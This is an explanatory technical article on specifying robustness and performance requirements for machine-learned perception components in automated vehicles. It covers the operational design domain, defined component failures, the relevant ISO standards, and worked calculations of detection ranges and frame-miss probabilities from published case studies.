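# Robustness requirements for machine-learned perception: performance across the operational design domain and under defined component failures

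## What the requirements cover: normal conditions, failures and situations outside the domain

A perception component is the part of an automated system that turns sensor data into descriptions of the surroundings, such as the location of a pedestrian or the approximate size of a car in the next lane. In automated road vehicles, its core is now commonly a trained model, usually a neural network, which developers fit to labelled examples instead of writing out its rules. A robustness requirement specifies the circumstances in which the component's performance has to hold. Safety engineers need these requirements because a detector that works well on a clear afternoon may miss a child in fog or get worse as the camera ages. The vehicle's designers have to know which of those cases they can leave to the detector and which they must handle some other way.

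*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement. A camera delivers raw frames, and software evens out the light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes each frame. The object detector then puts a box around each object and labels each box, for example as "car" or a type of traffic sign. An object database combines these results with those from other sensors, follows each object over time and estimates where it is heading. A decision component then chooses an action for the brakes, accelerator and steering.

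The component consists of the trained network (the model) and its pre- and post-processing, running on the vehicle's own computer. The distinction between model and component matters for testing. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that testing the model alone cannot show whether it meets a real-time deadline, because that depends on the hardware.

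Safety requirements start at the level of the vehicle. An example used in much of this field comes from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), a joint work of Bosch and the University of York. A self-driving car called Ego, the usual name for the vehicle under analysis, approaches a pedestrian crossing. The vehicle-level requirement is that "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing". This requirement would be the same if the car contained no machine learning. Engineers then divide it among the parts of the vehicle, and the detector must find the pedestrians in the right place and early enough for the car to stop. The safety case is the argument, with its supporting evidence, that the parts together make the vehicle acceptably safe in a stated context.

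### Why a trained model has no ordinary specification

With ordinary software, engineers would keep dividing the requirement until each piece of code had a written description of what it must do, which a reviewer could compare with the code line by line. A trained model has no such description. In supervised learning, the method behind most detectors, developers collect pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each xᵢ is an input such as an image and each yᵢ is its label. They assume that some unknown function f, recorded only in these examples, produced the labels, so that yᵢ = f(xᵢ). They then search for a function h that approximates f, adjusting its parameters until its error on the pairs is small.

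A single high-definition colour frame consists of more than six million numbers, so no collection of training frames comes close to covering the possible inputs. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training set as a specification of the learned component that is always incomplete. Safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, meaning that for an input between two training examples, the right output should lie between their labels and the model should produce it. This is hard to ensure for some algorithms. Even when every label is correct, a model can also learn something nobody intended. One classifier that was supposed to tell bears from dogs relied on the snow behind the bears.

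Writing the missing description by hand does not get far either. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, a survey of the literature, treat "pedestrian" as a concept that resists full specification. Is a man pushing a buggy one pedestrian or two? Does a person standing on a scooter count? The people who label images answer such questions by their own lights, and not always the same way twice. In one experiment that the survey cites, people labelled a set of web pages, labelled them again four weeks later, and on average matched their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. (Web pages are not street scenes, so the figure is an indication at best.)

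Hawkins and colleagues accept that developers may find it convenient to leave the requirements implicit in the data, but object that safety incidents are rare and that a data set is least informative about rare events. Shahbeigi and Hawkins see partial specification as a workable solution, in which developers write down the properties that matter for safety and leave the rest to learning. A robustness requirement is a partial specification of this sort. It sets how good the outputs must be and under what conditions, without specifying the correct output for any particular image.

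### The operational design domain

For road vehicles, the usual way to state those conditions is the operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from J3016, a taxonomy of driving automation from the engineering body SAE, and means the conditions in which designers intend an automated driving system to function. These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. Gauerhof and colleagues give Ego a fairly small ODD, covering UK roads in daylight and in variable weather that includes fog. To simplify, they assume that people cross only at the crossing.

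An ODD limits the conditions that a manufacturer has to cover. If the ODD excludes snow and darkness, the manufacturer does not have to show that its detector works in them, provided that something prevents the car from driving itself at those times. The range of situations within the ODD is still large. The National Academies report describes public roads as an open world, in which new kinds of objects and vehicles will turn up even within the declared domain.

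### Three requirements for one detector

Gauerhof and colleagues wrote the detector's safety requirements in three parts:

- RQ1, on performance: when Ego is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing "in their correct position". Two sub-requirements, RQ1.1 and RQ1.2, limit the share of video frames in which it may miss someone and the error in the position it gives.
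- RQ2, on robustness: the detector must perform "as required in all situations Ego may encounter" inside the ODD.
- RQ3, also on robustness: the detector must still perform "as required" when certain failures, named in advance, occur in other parts of the system.

RQ2 and RQ3 contain no figures of their own, because "as required" refers back to RQ1. They extend RQ1 over a range of circumstances, although a performance figure arguably means little until its conditions are stated. Let P(s, c) be the claim that the detector meets RQ1 in situation s while the system's hardware is in condition c. RQ2 requires P(s, healthy) for every s in the ODD, and RQ3 requires P(s, c) for every c on a list of defined failures. Neither allows lower performance, so the detector must do as well in fog as in sunshine, and as well behind a worn lens as behind a new one.

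RQ3 does not specify the situations s in which the detector must tolerate each failure. The natural reading is every situation in the ODD. This is much more demanding than it looks, because the detector must then cope with combinations such as a scratched lens and a low sun, and the number of combinations to examine is the number of situations multiplied by the number of failures. Specification writers who intend a weaker requirement need to state it.

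If Ego meets a situation outside the ODD, the system reverts to a fail-safe mode or to manual driving, so the detector does not have to handle that situation. The safety of the transition is a vehicle-level concern. RQ3 exists because parts wear out and break. Gauerhof and colleagues give the example of a camera lens, which picks up scratches over the years. They argue that since owners cannot avoid this, normal wear must not impair detection. They leave failures that the specification does not name, or that nobody anticipated, to be addressed in the vehicle-level safety case.

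The table shows who is responsible for what. A failure is "defined" if the specification names it and its severity stays within the stated limit. A named failure that exceeds its limit counts as undefined.

| | No failure | Defined failure | Undefined failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | Perception component (RQ1, RQ2) | Perception component (RQ3) | Vehicle-level safety case |
| Outside the ODD | Vehicle: fail-safe or manual mode | Vehicle: fail-safe or manual mode | Vehicle-level safety case, including the fallback |

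The entries for a failure that coincides with an ODD exit are inferred from the two reasons above. Under RQ2's rationale, the detector has no requirements to meet outside the ODD, and a failure at the same time is no reason to impose any.

The requirements on the perception component cover two of the six cells, and its designers can shrink both by narrowing the ODD or shortening the list of failures. If the list is empty, any detector satisfies RQ3. Shrinking the cells is legitimate only if the engineers responsible for the vehicle know which situations and failures are left to them and have a response to each. The scheme also presupposes that the vehicle can detect which cell it is in. The National Academies report warns that a function for detecting ODD exits may itself rely on learned, error-prone perception, for instance to recognise fog.

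The 2020 work contributes a structure for the three requirements but does not establish whether a real detector can meet the two on robustness, RQ2 and RQ3. Gauerhof and colleagues trained a network on a public set of street videos but could not assess either requirement with it, because the videos came from too few places and no images from worn sensors existed to test against.

### How the split relates to the two road-vehicle standards

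Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divide up the safety of vehicle electronics along a similar line.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. Its vocabulary volume, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail, an error as a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one, and a failure as the end of a part's intended behaviour because of a fault. A cracked solder joint inside a camera would be a fault, the resulting black band across the picture an error, and the loss of a usable picture a failure. In the volume on safety management, ISO (2018) excludes "the nominal performance of E/E systems" (electrical and/or electronic systems), so the standard does not cover how well a detector works when nothing has broken.

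*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise from "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the specification was inadequate or that the system, built as specified and free of faults, does not perform well enough. ISO (2022) lists among the causes an inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to varying sensor input or diverse environmental conditions, and it identifies machine learning as a technology to which these causes particularly apply. For example, ISO 21448 applies when the camera and computer are both working without faults but the system misses a pedestrian under an umbrella.

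So RQ1 and RQ2 correspond roughly to ISO 21448, and RQ3 to ISO 26262. Gauerhof and colleagues mention ISO 26262 to note that it does not consider machine-learned models, but they do not draw this correspondence. It is useful as a first approximation but inaccurate in a few places.

Under a broad definition of a fault, a detector that misses people under umbrellas because its training data contained no umbrellas has a design defect, and ISO 26262 covers design defects as systematic faults. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted this way. It covers them in a separate standard, ISO 21448, because ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and addresses deviations from it, whereas an insufficient function needs different remedies.

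RQ3 also falls partly under each standard. If a few rows of the image sensor go dead, that malfunction belongs to ISO 26262. The network itself has no fault, and its ability to find the pedestrian in the damaged picture is a matter of performance on unusual input, which looks much more like the "sensor input variations" of ISO 21448. An engineer who wants to show that a detector satisfies RQ3 probably needs both the failure analysis of ISO 26262 and the performance evaluation of ISO 21448.

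Some conditions degrade a sensor without breaking it. *Automotive Industry Insights*, from the industry standards association ASAM, classes damage to a camera sensor as a malfunction, outside the scope of ISO 21448. Yet ISO 21448 gives a sensor blocked by ice as an example of something that calls for a fallback. The scratched lens falls in between, since the glass has aged but no circuit has failed. A team that lists only electronic faults as failures may omit ice, dirt and wear, and so may a team that describes the ODD in terms of weather and roads. These conditions then appear in no requirement, and under the table above they fall to the vehicle-level safety case, where the team writing it may not expect them.

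ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), numbered ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 to handle malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 to handle its functional insufficiencies. It keeps the two distinct but covers both in one safety argument for the AI system. ISO judged that applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast for it to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable level of risk, so it concentrates on how each project should build its own argument. The three-part split is still useful for organising the requirements that the argument has to support.

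### What "robustness" means here

In machine-learning research, robustness often has a narrower meaning than in RQ2 and RQ3. A model h is robust at an image x if h(x + δ) = h(x) for every change δ smaller than some small number ε, where the size of δ might be its Euclidean length across all the pixels. An adversary who searches for the worst δ can often change the model's answer with an alteration that a person would hardly notice. Researchers have also fooled vision systems in the physical world with stickers. For some classes of small change, mathematical methods can certify that no change in the class alters the model's answer, but according to the National Academies these classes are very restrictive and the methods do not scale to large networks.

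A guarantee of this kind is little evidence that a system meets RQ2, because fog changes nearly every pixel in the frame, and by far more than any ε for which such a proof is likely to succeed. A carefully chosen sticker may still cause a detector to fail even if it passes every test in fog. Robustness to small changes also requires a constant output, whereas RQ2 allows the output to vary with the weather as long as it stays within the limits of RQ1. For example, a pedestrian's box may shift by a few centimetres in the rain.

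The definition closest to the three-part split comes from AMLAS, the University of York's method for building a safety case for a learned component. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each supplies evidence and a template for its part of the safety argument. Every set of requirements must cover both performance and robustness. Hawkins and colleagues define performance through quantitative measures such as classification accuracy, and robustness as the model's ability to perform well on inputs "different but similar to those present in the training data". These differences include environmental uncertainty, such as flooded roads, and variability in the system itself, such as sensor failure. These two categories match RQ2 and RQ3.

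The definitions still differ in that AMLAS measures distance from the training data, whereas RQ2 refers to the declared ODD. They diverge whenever the data do not cover the ODD, as in the crossing example, where the ODD included fog but the videos contained none. RQ2 requires the detector to work in fog regardless, but under the AMLAS definition one could argue that fog is too unlike the training data to count. AMLAS addresses this by requiring developers to collect data along the dimensions of variation that they expect in operation. Paterson and colleagues keep the 2021 definition and show how to make it specific. As with RQ1 and RQ2, they set a minimum score for a stop-sign detector, then require the same score across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light and obscuration.

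AMLAS covers only the component. Its companion method for the whole system, SACE, includes stages for hazardous failures and for safe operation outside the defined context. These stages roughly correspond to the cells of the table for which the perception component is not responsible. Shahbeigi and Hawkins, one of whom helped write the AMLAS guidance, criticise both methods for giving little detailed help with writing clear requirements or judging whether they are sufficient. They also find no agreed formal definition of robustness in the literature, and complain that many authors reduce it to image noise or adversarial attacks without considering where the system will operate.

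Adversarial attacks have no obvious place in this split. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and ISO covers attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities in a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. An adversarial sticker on a road sign exploits no vulnerability in the usual sense, because nobody has broken into a system. The National Academies report recommends that developers include the attacks a system must withstand in their operational scenarios, which would put the sticker under RQ2. Gauerhof and colleagues mention their lack of adversarial testing under a data requirement derived from RQ3, as if an attack were a type of failure. Either choice is defensible, but developers have to specify one, because the requirements do not cover an attack that is neither a situation in the ODD nor a defined failure.

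## Setting the performance that must be maintained

RQ2 and RQ3 require the detector to perform "as required", so they are only as clear as the figures in RQ1. Safety engineers derive those figures from the vehicle-level requirement, which here is that Ego stops for someone on the crossing. They work out what the detector must report and how early, and then what score the trained model has to reach on test data. Each step relies on facts about the rest of the vehicle, such as its top speed, brakes and the number of frames its tracking software needs. If the written requirement omits those facts, nobody can tell later whether its figures are still valid.

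### From stopping distance to detection range

Gauerhof and colleagues based the 50 metres in RQ1 on the distance Ego needs to stop comfortably, since they consider excessive braking for pedestrians unacceptable. They estimate this distance at around 50 metres, assuming a top speed of 60 km/h and a deceleration of roughly 20 km/h per second on a damp road.

Braking at that rate accounts for only half of the distance. A car that slows at a constant rate a from speed v stops within v²/2a. Here v is 16.7 m/s and a is 5.6 m/s², which gives 25 metres, covered in three seconds. The other 25 metres correspond to 1.5 seconds of travel at full speed before the brakes act:

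d = v·t + v²/2a = 16.7 × 1.5 + 25 ≈ 50 m

The paper does not mention the 1.5 seconds. It is a plausible allowance, because software needs time to decide and brakes need time to build up pressure. But 50 metres is also the initial speed multiplied by the three seconds of braking, so the figure may come from a mistaken calculation that ignores the car slowing down. If the allowance is deliberate, an engineer who later installs a slower planner knows how much delay the design can absorb. Otherwise, the requirement contains an unplanned margin that someone may later remove.

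Requirements engineers write this dependence as D, S ⊨ R, meaning that under domain assumptions D, a system that meets specification S satisfies requirement R. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies this notation to a pedestrian-braking system. For the crossing, R is that Ego stops, S is that the detector identifies pedestrians at 50 metres, and D includes the speed, braking rate and delay. If D is wrong, R can fail even though the detector meets S. At 70 km/h, with the same delay and braking rate, the car needs 63 metres to stop. At 60 km/h on a surface that allows only half the braking rate, it needs 75 metres.

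The remedy is to write D into the requirement. RQ1 would then apply at speeds up to 60 km/h, with a deceleration of at least 5.6 m/s² and no more than 1.5 seconds between identification and braking. The vehicle's designers would have to guarantee all three, and a change to any of them would mean reassessing the 50-metre figure.

Two further details of RQ1 depend on the surrounding system. Gauerhof and colleagues want Ego to detect pedestrians confidently by the 50-metre point, so the detector has to start finding them somewhat earlier. They also count anyone within one metre of the crossing as about to cross, and they allow an error of up to 50 centimetres in the reported position. A person standing 90 centimetres away could therefore be reported at 1.4 metres, and a decision component that applied the one-metre rule to the reported position would ignore them. To include everyone within one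 metre, that component would need to use a limit of 1.5 metres.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives enough figures to check the whole budget of an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A neural network looks for "No Entry" signs, and the system alerts the crew. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 m/s) and brakes at up to 6 m/s², the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the network must detect signs from at most 85 metres. By the formula above, the pilot's reaction uses 46 metres, more than half the budget, and braking uses 20. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign. Pai allows 12 images for this, which fits a rate of about ten a second.

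### How many frames the detector may miss

RQ1.1 allows the detector to miss an object in at most "1 in 5 frames" of a video sequence. Gauerhof and colleagues give two reasons for tolerating these misses: limited computing power on board may prevent the model from finding every object in every frame, and the next component in the chain ignores changes that last a single frame. At the camera's rate of 30 frames a second, five frames last a sixth of a second.

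The wording allows at least two readings. It could limit the average miss rate to 20%, or it could forbid more than one miss in any five consecutive frames. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames and each miss is independent of the others. The average is well within 20%. The probability that a five-frame window contains two or more misses is

1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.08

About one window in twelve therefore breaks the stricter reading. There are 41 overlapping windows in 1.5 seconds of video, so the detector would break it about three times on a typical approach. The justification refers to single-frame changes, so the stricter reading is probably the intended one. No real detector can satisfy that reading without exception, so the requirement needs to include a probability.

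*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) adapts the crossing requirements to SMIRK, an open-source demonstrator of pedestrian emergency braking that runs in a simulator. In 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector may miss any given pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one frame (20%). If misses are independent, this allows a miss rate of about 3.3% per frame. A separate SMIRK requirement allows a 7% miss rate within 50 metres, but a detector at that limit would fail the five-frame requirement in about 4% of sequences, so the five-frame requirement is stricter.

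The SMIRK figures also have weaknesses. SMIRK processes ten frames a second, so its five frames last half a second, three times as long as Ego's, although both requirements are written as "1 in 5". The developers took the required accuracy of 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked it against SMIRK's tests. The written requirement allows 1% of windows to fail, but the developers use a limit of 3% in their results table, so they count the 2.3% failure rate on the verification data as a pass.

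The window calculations so far assume that misses are independent, but in video they tend to cluster because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. If the detector misses a pedestrian because a parked van hides their legs or their dark coat blends into a hedge, it is likely to miss them in the next frame too. In SMIRK's internal tests, windows with two or more misses were around 70 times as common as independence would predict.

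In addition to a frame-level requirement, the specification needs a limit on the probability of missing a person for the whole time in which the car could still have stopped. A frame-level requirement cannot distinguish between a detector that misses each pedestrian at random in 10% of frames and one that finds nine pedestrians out of ten in every frame but never finds the tenth. Their average miss rates are identical, and their window statistics are similar, at 8% and 10%. Over the 45 frames of a 1.5-second approach, the first detector has a 10⁻⁴⁵ probability of missing a given pedestrian in every frame, whereas the second misses one pedestrian in ten throughout.

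Pai's derivation is the clearest attempt to connect the two levels. Aviation authorities set numerical safety objectives for failures of aircraft functions, with stricter numbers for more severe effects. Engineers conventionally divide these objectives only among hardware components and rely on rigorous development processes for software, but Pai also gives the learned component a number. Losing the sign alert counts as a minor failure condition, with an allowed probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The safety assessment gives missed signs a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, so the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

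The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it fails when the network misses 7 or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

P(fail) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7, …, 12

The sum reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at p = 0.1, where the sum is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. An earlier assessment of the same braking system used a Poisson distribution with a threshold of five detections and allowed p up to 0.19. With the same threshold, Pai's binomial model allows only about 0.177.

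Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting requirements so long as engineers verify the finished component on realistic, correlated sequences. This is right if they verify the requirement on whole sequences. Meeting the per-image limit alone does not ensure that the component meets the objective. A network that misses one sign in ten in all 12 images, and the rest in none, has a per-image miss rate of exactly 0.1 but fails 500 times as often as the objective allows. Per-image limits are attractive because they are easier to test than the failure rate per sign. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate per sign is below 2 × 10⁻⁴ takes about 15,000 independent encounters with no failure.

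The requirements must also limit false detections. Gauerhof and colleagues leave unnecessary stops out of their example, but SMIRK's developers treat braking for a false detection as a serious hazard. A driver can brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but cannot counteract emergency braking that the system starts by mistake.

### The lane-centring case

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published attempt to trace numerical requirements from a road vehicle down to its machine-learned model. The car in the study drives at 31 m/s on a US highway and keeps to the middle of a 3.7-metre lane. A network finds the lane markings in the camera image, a tracker estimates the car's offset from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers.

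The top-level requirement is that the car stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. This yields two requirements for perception. The error in the lateral offset must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. When the tracker loses the markings, it may extrapolate from earlier detections for at most 0.94 seconds.

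The car is 1.8 metres wide, so when centred it has 0.95 metres on each side, and an error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres. The paper does not state the frame rate, but it later equates the 0.94 seconds with 94 frames, which implies 100 frames a second. At that rate the 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car covers 44 metres. The paper leaves the full derivations of the 0.66 metres and the 143 frames to later work. The 0.94 seconds may be the time a car needs to move 0.66 metres sideways, since accelerating and then decelerating at the paper's stated maximum of 3 m/s² would take 2√(0.66/3) ≈ 0.94 seconds.

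Shahbeigi and colleagues object that conventional requirement templates have no place for probabilities or for the number of inputs. Such templates yield requirements like "When lane markings are visible, the lane detector shall output the detected lane positions", which a detector could satisfy while being wrong much of the time. The researchers' own syntax has eight elements. The table applies it to RQ1.1 and shows what that requirement lacks.

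| Element | What it specifies | RQ1.1 in this form |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the ODD in which the requirement applies | UK roads in daylight, up to 60 km/h |
| Condition | When it applies | Ego nearing the crossing, a pedestrian within 1 m of it |
| Metric | The quantity to measure | Frames in which the detector misses the pedestrian |
| Relation | How the metric compares with the limit | No more than |
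| Acceptance criterion | The limit | 1 |
| Input number | The run of inputs over which to measure | Any 5 consecutive frames at 30 per second |
| Probability of failure | How often the component may break the limit | Not stated |
| Confidence | How certain the claim must be | Not stated |

The case study is less convincing where it turns these component requirements into thresholds for the model. It requires developers to eliminate systematic failures, in which certain inputs always defeat the model, because these can persist with certainty. If testing uncovers one, developers must repeat the safety process. For errors that are only correlated, the case study uses a growth model in which each failure makes the next more likely by a factor of 1.05. It requires the probability of failing for 143 consecutive frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and concludes that the failure rate per frame must be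 below 0.027, so accuracy must be at least 0.973.

They do not print the formula, but 0.027 comes out if one multiplies 143 terms, starting at p and growing by 5% each time:

p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = p¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

These terms are supposed to be probabilities, but with p = 0.027 they exceed 1 from about the 75th frame onwards. If they are capped at 1, the same target allows a failure rate of 24%. The next table compares these results with those under two extreme assumptions.

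| Assumption about successive failures | Highest failure rate per frame that meets the target |
|---|---|
| Independent | 86% |
| Likelihood grows by 5% per frame, capped at certainty | 24% |
| Likelihood grows by 5% per frame, no cap (the published figure) | 2.7% |
| A failure, once begun, lasts all 143 frames | 0.00000006% |

The answer therefore depends largely on the assumption about correlation, and the case study gives no measurements to support the factor of 1.05. The target is also unclear. If 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to each run of 143 frames, the hourly total is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, because an hour contains about 2,500 separate runs. This total is some 300 times the perception budget.

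The paper derives a requirement of 0.973 but sets it at 0.889, explaining that in practice the derived figure is balanced against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results". This quadruples the permitted error rate, from 2.7% to 11.1%. Mitigations elsewhere in the vehicle could justify the increase, but then they should appear as requirements on the parts that provide them, with a figure for how many errors they catch. Validation results are a worse reason, because a threshold that developers adjust to what the perception model achieved is no longer derived from the hazard. A requirement of 0.889 would meet the target under the capped version of the probability model, but the published version gives about 4 × 10⁷⁸, which is not a valid probability.

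A reader can reproduce only one of the remaining thresholds, the limit of 0.798 on the share of frames without a detection. It is the 94th root of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, a calculation that treats frames as independent, although the calculation of 0.027 treats them as correlated. The paper then reports exploring combinations of errors within these limits and arriving at a recall (the share of real markings that the model finds) above 0.910 and a precision (the share of its detections that are real) above 0.995. The two limits alone would permit a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.87, so the published values must rest on some further choice. The published values also make the accuracy threshold redundant, since any model that meets both has an accuracy of at least 0.906.

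The last requirement limits the average "mean squared error" of correct detections to 0.66 metres, but squared error is measured in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is above the limit the requirement is meant to enforce. Individual errors can also exceed that limit even when the average is within it.

Shahbeigi and colleagues present this as a first case study and promise fuller derivations. Every threshold can be traced to a higher-level requirement, but several of the numbers do not follow from the higher-level numbers.

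Control engineers can also relate perception error to vehicle behaviour through a perception contract, an explicit bound on the error that they can use in a proof about the controller. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) lists lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight among the systems that researchers have verified with such contracts. With a contract, engineers do not have to divide up a probability budget, but they still have to show that the network stays within the bound, and rain and fog can enlarge its errors.

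### Stop signs and the problem with an average

For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues describe a derivation that starts with a careful human driver. Engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, and divide by the number of signs a car meets over that distance to get a probability per sign. From the frame rate and the decision logic they then work out how many frames must contain a detection. The authors give no numbers for these intermediate steps. They arrive at three safety requirements:

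- SR1: the detector shall correctly detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability of detecting a stop sign where none exists shall be below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: detections shall be within 1.2 metres of the sign's true position.

SR1 has the same weakness as RQ1.1, since a detector could miss one sign in twenty all the way from 80 metres to the stop line and still reach 95%. Whether SR2 is strict enough depends heavily on the decision component. At 30 frames a second, a 1% false detection rate would produce a phantom sign about every three seconds, which is tolerable only if the car never acts on a single frame alone.

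A single requirement for the model, MLR1, then replaces all three. It sets a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, the usual score for object detectors. A detector attaches a confidence value to each box it draws, and a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box sufficiently. Overlap is measured as intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. As the evaluator lowers the confidence threshold for counting a box, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, and mean average precision averages this over the object classes.

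A high average precision does not guarantee that the detector meets SR1. For example, a detector might find 90% of stop signs with no false alarms but miss the rest at every confidence setting. Its average precision would be 0.90, which meets MLR1, but it would miss twice as many signs as SR1 allows. Average precision also combines results from all confidence settings, although the car uses only one. If most signs in the test set are nearby, good results on them can hide poor results at 80 metres.

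The overlap measure is also a poor guide to position in metres. For a sign 75 centimetres wide, the common overlap threshold of 0.5 permits a sideways error of 25 centimetres, well within SR3. But it also permits a correctly centred box that is 29% too small in each dimension. A system that judged distance from the sign's apparent size would then place a sign 80 metres away at 113 metres.

Paterson and colleagues recognise that the threshold needs justification, and they propose to compute distances from the video and show that an overlap which violates the required score also violates SR3. As worded, this shows that a detector which meets SR3 also meets the score, but the safety argument depends on the converse, that a detector which meets the score also meets SR3. It would be simpler to compare candidate models by average precision and test the chosen one directly against SR1 to SR3, at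 the confidence setting the car will use.

### Refining requirements under ISO/PAS 8800

The British Standards Institution (BSI) has published the same stop-sign example in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide to the 2024 document on AI safety in road vehicles. According to the scope that BSI reproduces, ISO/PAS 8800 applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. The guide covers only functional insufficiencies, on the assumption that engineers deal with hardware faults elsewhere, so it helps with RQ1 and RQ2 but offers little for RQ3.

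Developers first define the input space in two parts. The semantic part describes the roads, weather and objects in the ODD, and the syntactic part describes the data itself, such as image size and resolution. Developers then refine the safety requirements that the vehicle's designers have allocated to the AI system. Each refined requirement must trace to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a known cause of inadequate performance. Developers must also justify that the refined set is sufficient, and revise it as design and testing reveal new problems.

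ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to report to the team responsible for the encompassing system when the AI system cannot meet a requirement, or meets it only in part of the input space. If the stop-sign detector reaches 95% at 60 metres but not at 80, the vehicle's designers can then reduce the top speed or add a second source of information, such as a map. Without such a report, developers may be tempted to lower the threshold themselves.

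Hawkins arrives at the same MLR1, with the same reversed justification, but words SR2 differently. It says that where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This presumably means the component must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames, but the literal wording could also permit false detections in 98% of frames. A template with separate fields for the metric, the relation and the limit would have prevented this ambiguity.

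### What practitioners find difficult

The published examples come mostly from researchers, who can choose convenient numbers. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people at five companies in late 2021 and early 2022. Breaking requirements down came up in every interview. One participant described the classical method, which starts with a limit of one collision in a billion hours and breaks it down, through a functional architecture, into requirements for smaller and smaller parts. Others said that this method works until it reaches the learned component. One said it was impossible to capture an autonomous vehicle's behaviour with requirements, and expected to start with a rough set and refine it through road tests.

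Participants could often estimate the accuracy a function needs, but had trouble translating it into requirements on training data and labels. One, who works on image quality, can specify sharpness precisely but finds that the relation between sharpness and the model's performance is far from linear. Another asked whether perfect recall would be good enough if half the detections were false. Customers sometimes give labelling suppliers precise accuracy targets that can't be met with the customers' own images.

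To keep the targets for each component achievable, one participant's team uses several algorithms and sensors in parallel, so that they are unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. This approach is sound, but it again assumes independence, here between sensors. Two sensors that each miss 1% of pedestrians will together miss 0.01% if their failures are independent, but up to 1% if fog impairs both.

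Requirements also go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 people from automotive companies and research institutes between March and June 2025. They found that accuracy thresholds, prediction horizons and acceptable margins of uncertainty often lag behind the software, because teams retrain models and replace sensors faster than they revise documents. A new camera changes the resolution and range that older figures depend on, and a faster computer changes the reaction time. Either could invalidate Ego's 50 metres, five-frame window or unstated 1.5 seconds, and a team can check these assumptions only if someone has written them down.

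## Writing the requirement for every situation in the domain

RQ2 applies to every situation that Ego may encounter inside the ODD. Nobody can test this as written, because an ODD such as "UK roads in daylight" sets limits without listing the situations within them. To make RQ2 testable, engineers choose the attributes that affect the detector, divide each one into ranges, and state which performance figures apply to which combinations. They can overlook a situation at any of these steps.

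### From a taxonomy to a list of attributes

Engineers usually start from a published taxonomy of the attributes an ODD may need to mention. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sorts these attributes under three headings. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as lanes, junctions, road surfaces and temporary structures. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, illumination and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The standard drew on an earlier British specification, PAS 1883. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) describes the 2025 edition of PAS 1883 as a guide to implementing ISO 34503. ASAM (2025) has released a data format called OpenODD for exchanging ODD descriptions between software tools.

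Many attributes in the taxonomy have no effect on a given model. In their lane-centring case study, Shahbeigi and colleagues ask machine-learning engineers, safety experts and domain specialists to decide together which attributes are relevant. They would keep road surface quality because it affects lane detection, but suggest that ambient temperature may not matter. Dropping irrelevant attributes reduces the number of combinations. The dropped attributes stay in the ODD with a tag, so that later readers know they were left out deliberately.

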